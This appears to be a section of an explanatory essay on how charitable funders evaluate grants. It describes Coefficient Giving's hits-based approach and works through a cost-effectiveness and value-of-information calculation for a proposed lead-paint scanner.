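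Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes the current version. Staff can fund a project without a consensus, but not if they can't say what success would look like. They forecast each grant's chance of success and track how those forecasts turn out. Because they suspect their models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, they see some practical reason to prefer safer grants.

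Coefficient Giving counts its support for David Baker's work on protein design among its hits. It began funding his laboratory on a large scale in 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also lists disappointments, including research on genetically altering mosquitoes, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. These examples don't show whether the whole portfolio did better than safer grants would have.

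Even a complete record of results might not show for a long time whether a funder's estimates are any good. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $1 million, each with a 5 percent chance of preventing 20,000 deaths. The expected cost is $1,000 per life saved, far less than for malaria nets. But there is a 36 percent chance that all twenty grants fail, which would leave the funder with the same record as one whose ideas were worthless. Tracking forecasts of earlier steps in each theory of change helps, because those results arrive sooner and there are more of them.

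### A disagreement about a lead scanner

The table shows what can stop a grant under each procedure, what puts the options in order, and what happens when the methods disagree.

| Procedure | What can stop a grant | What ranks the options | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Usually the bar, sometimes doubts outside the model | Best-guess cost-effectiveness | Staff re-examine both the inputs and their intuition |
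| ACE | Staff judgement | A mixture of estimates and judgement | Staff weigh them together |
| Ambitious Impact | A broken link, before the cost model | Weighted scores, then cost estimates | Researchers can return to the weak link |
| Health technology assessment | The committee | Cost-effectiveness, alongside other criteria | The committee deliberates |
| Coefficient Giving | Unclear goals or a return below the bar | Expected impact per dollar | Senior staff approve grants but often defer to specialists |

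Coefficient Giving gives an example of turning a theory of change into a cost-effectiveness estimate. A team wanted $350,000 to develop a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. For the project to work, official bodies would have to confirm the scanner's accuracy, regulators would have to use it in countries where lead paint is a serious problem, and its use would have to reduce the lead in paint on sale. Coefficient Giving multiplied its best guesses for these steps and expected the scanner to cut the world's lead burden by 0.16 percent, worth about 23,000 years of healthy life.

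Coefficient Giving measures benefits in units, each equal to the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. The grant would therefore produce about 6,500 units per dollar. Coefficient Giving made the grant because its bar for funding is 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50.

Suppose a colleague reads the theory of change and doubts the second link, because regulators in many poor countries lack the staff to test paint. We can use the cost model to check how much this doubt matters. The estimated return is 3.25 times the bar, so the grant still passes if the chance that regulators use the scanner is up to 3.25 times lower than assumed. If the original guess was 30 percent, anything above about 9 percent is enough. If the colleague thinks the chance is only 5 percent, the return falls to about 1,080,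 which is below the bar, so the colleague would reject a grant that the original estimate supports.

They could average their views. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected return is about 3,800 units per dollar, still well above the bar. Or they could ask the regulators first. If they learned that the colleague was right, they could spend the $350,000 on something else that just meets the bar and gain about 920 more units per dollar. There is a 50 percent chance of that, so a definite answer is worth about 160 million units, as much as $80,000 would achieve at the bar. Spending $20,000 on interviews would therefore be worthwhile if the answers were reliable and the delay did little harm.

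This works because the colleague's doubt is about a link already in the model. If the colleague instead worried that manufacturers would replace lead with another poison, changing the existing probabilities wouldn't address that. Someone would have to add the new harm to the theory of change, estimate its size and recalculate the return before giving the 6,500 figure much weight.
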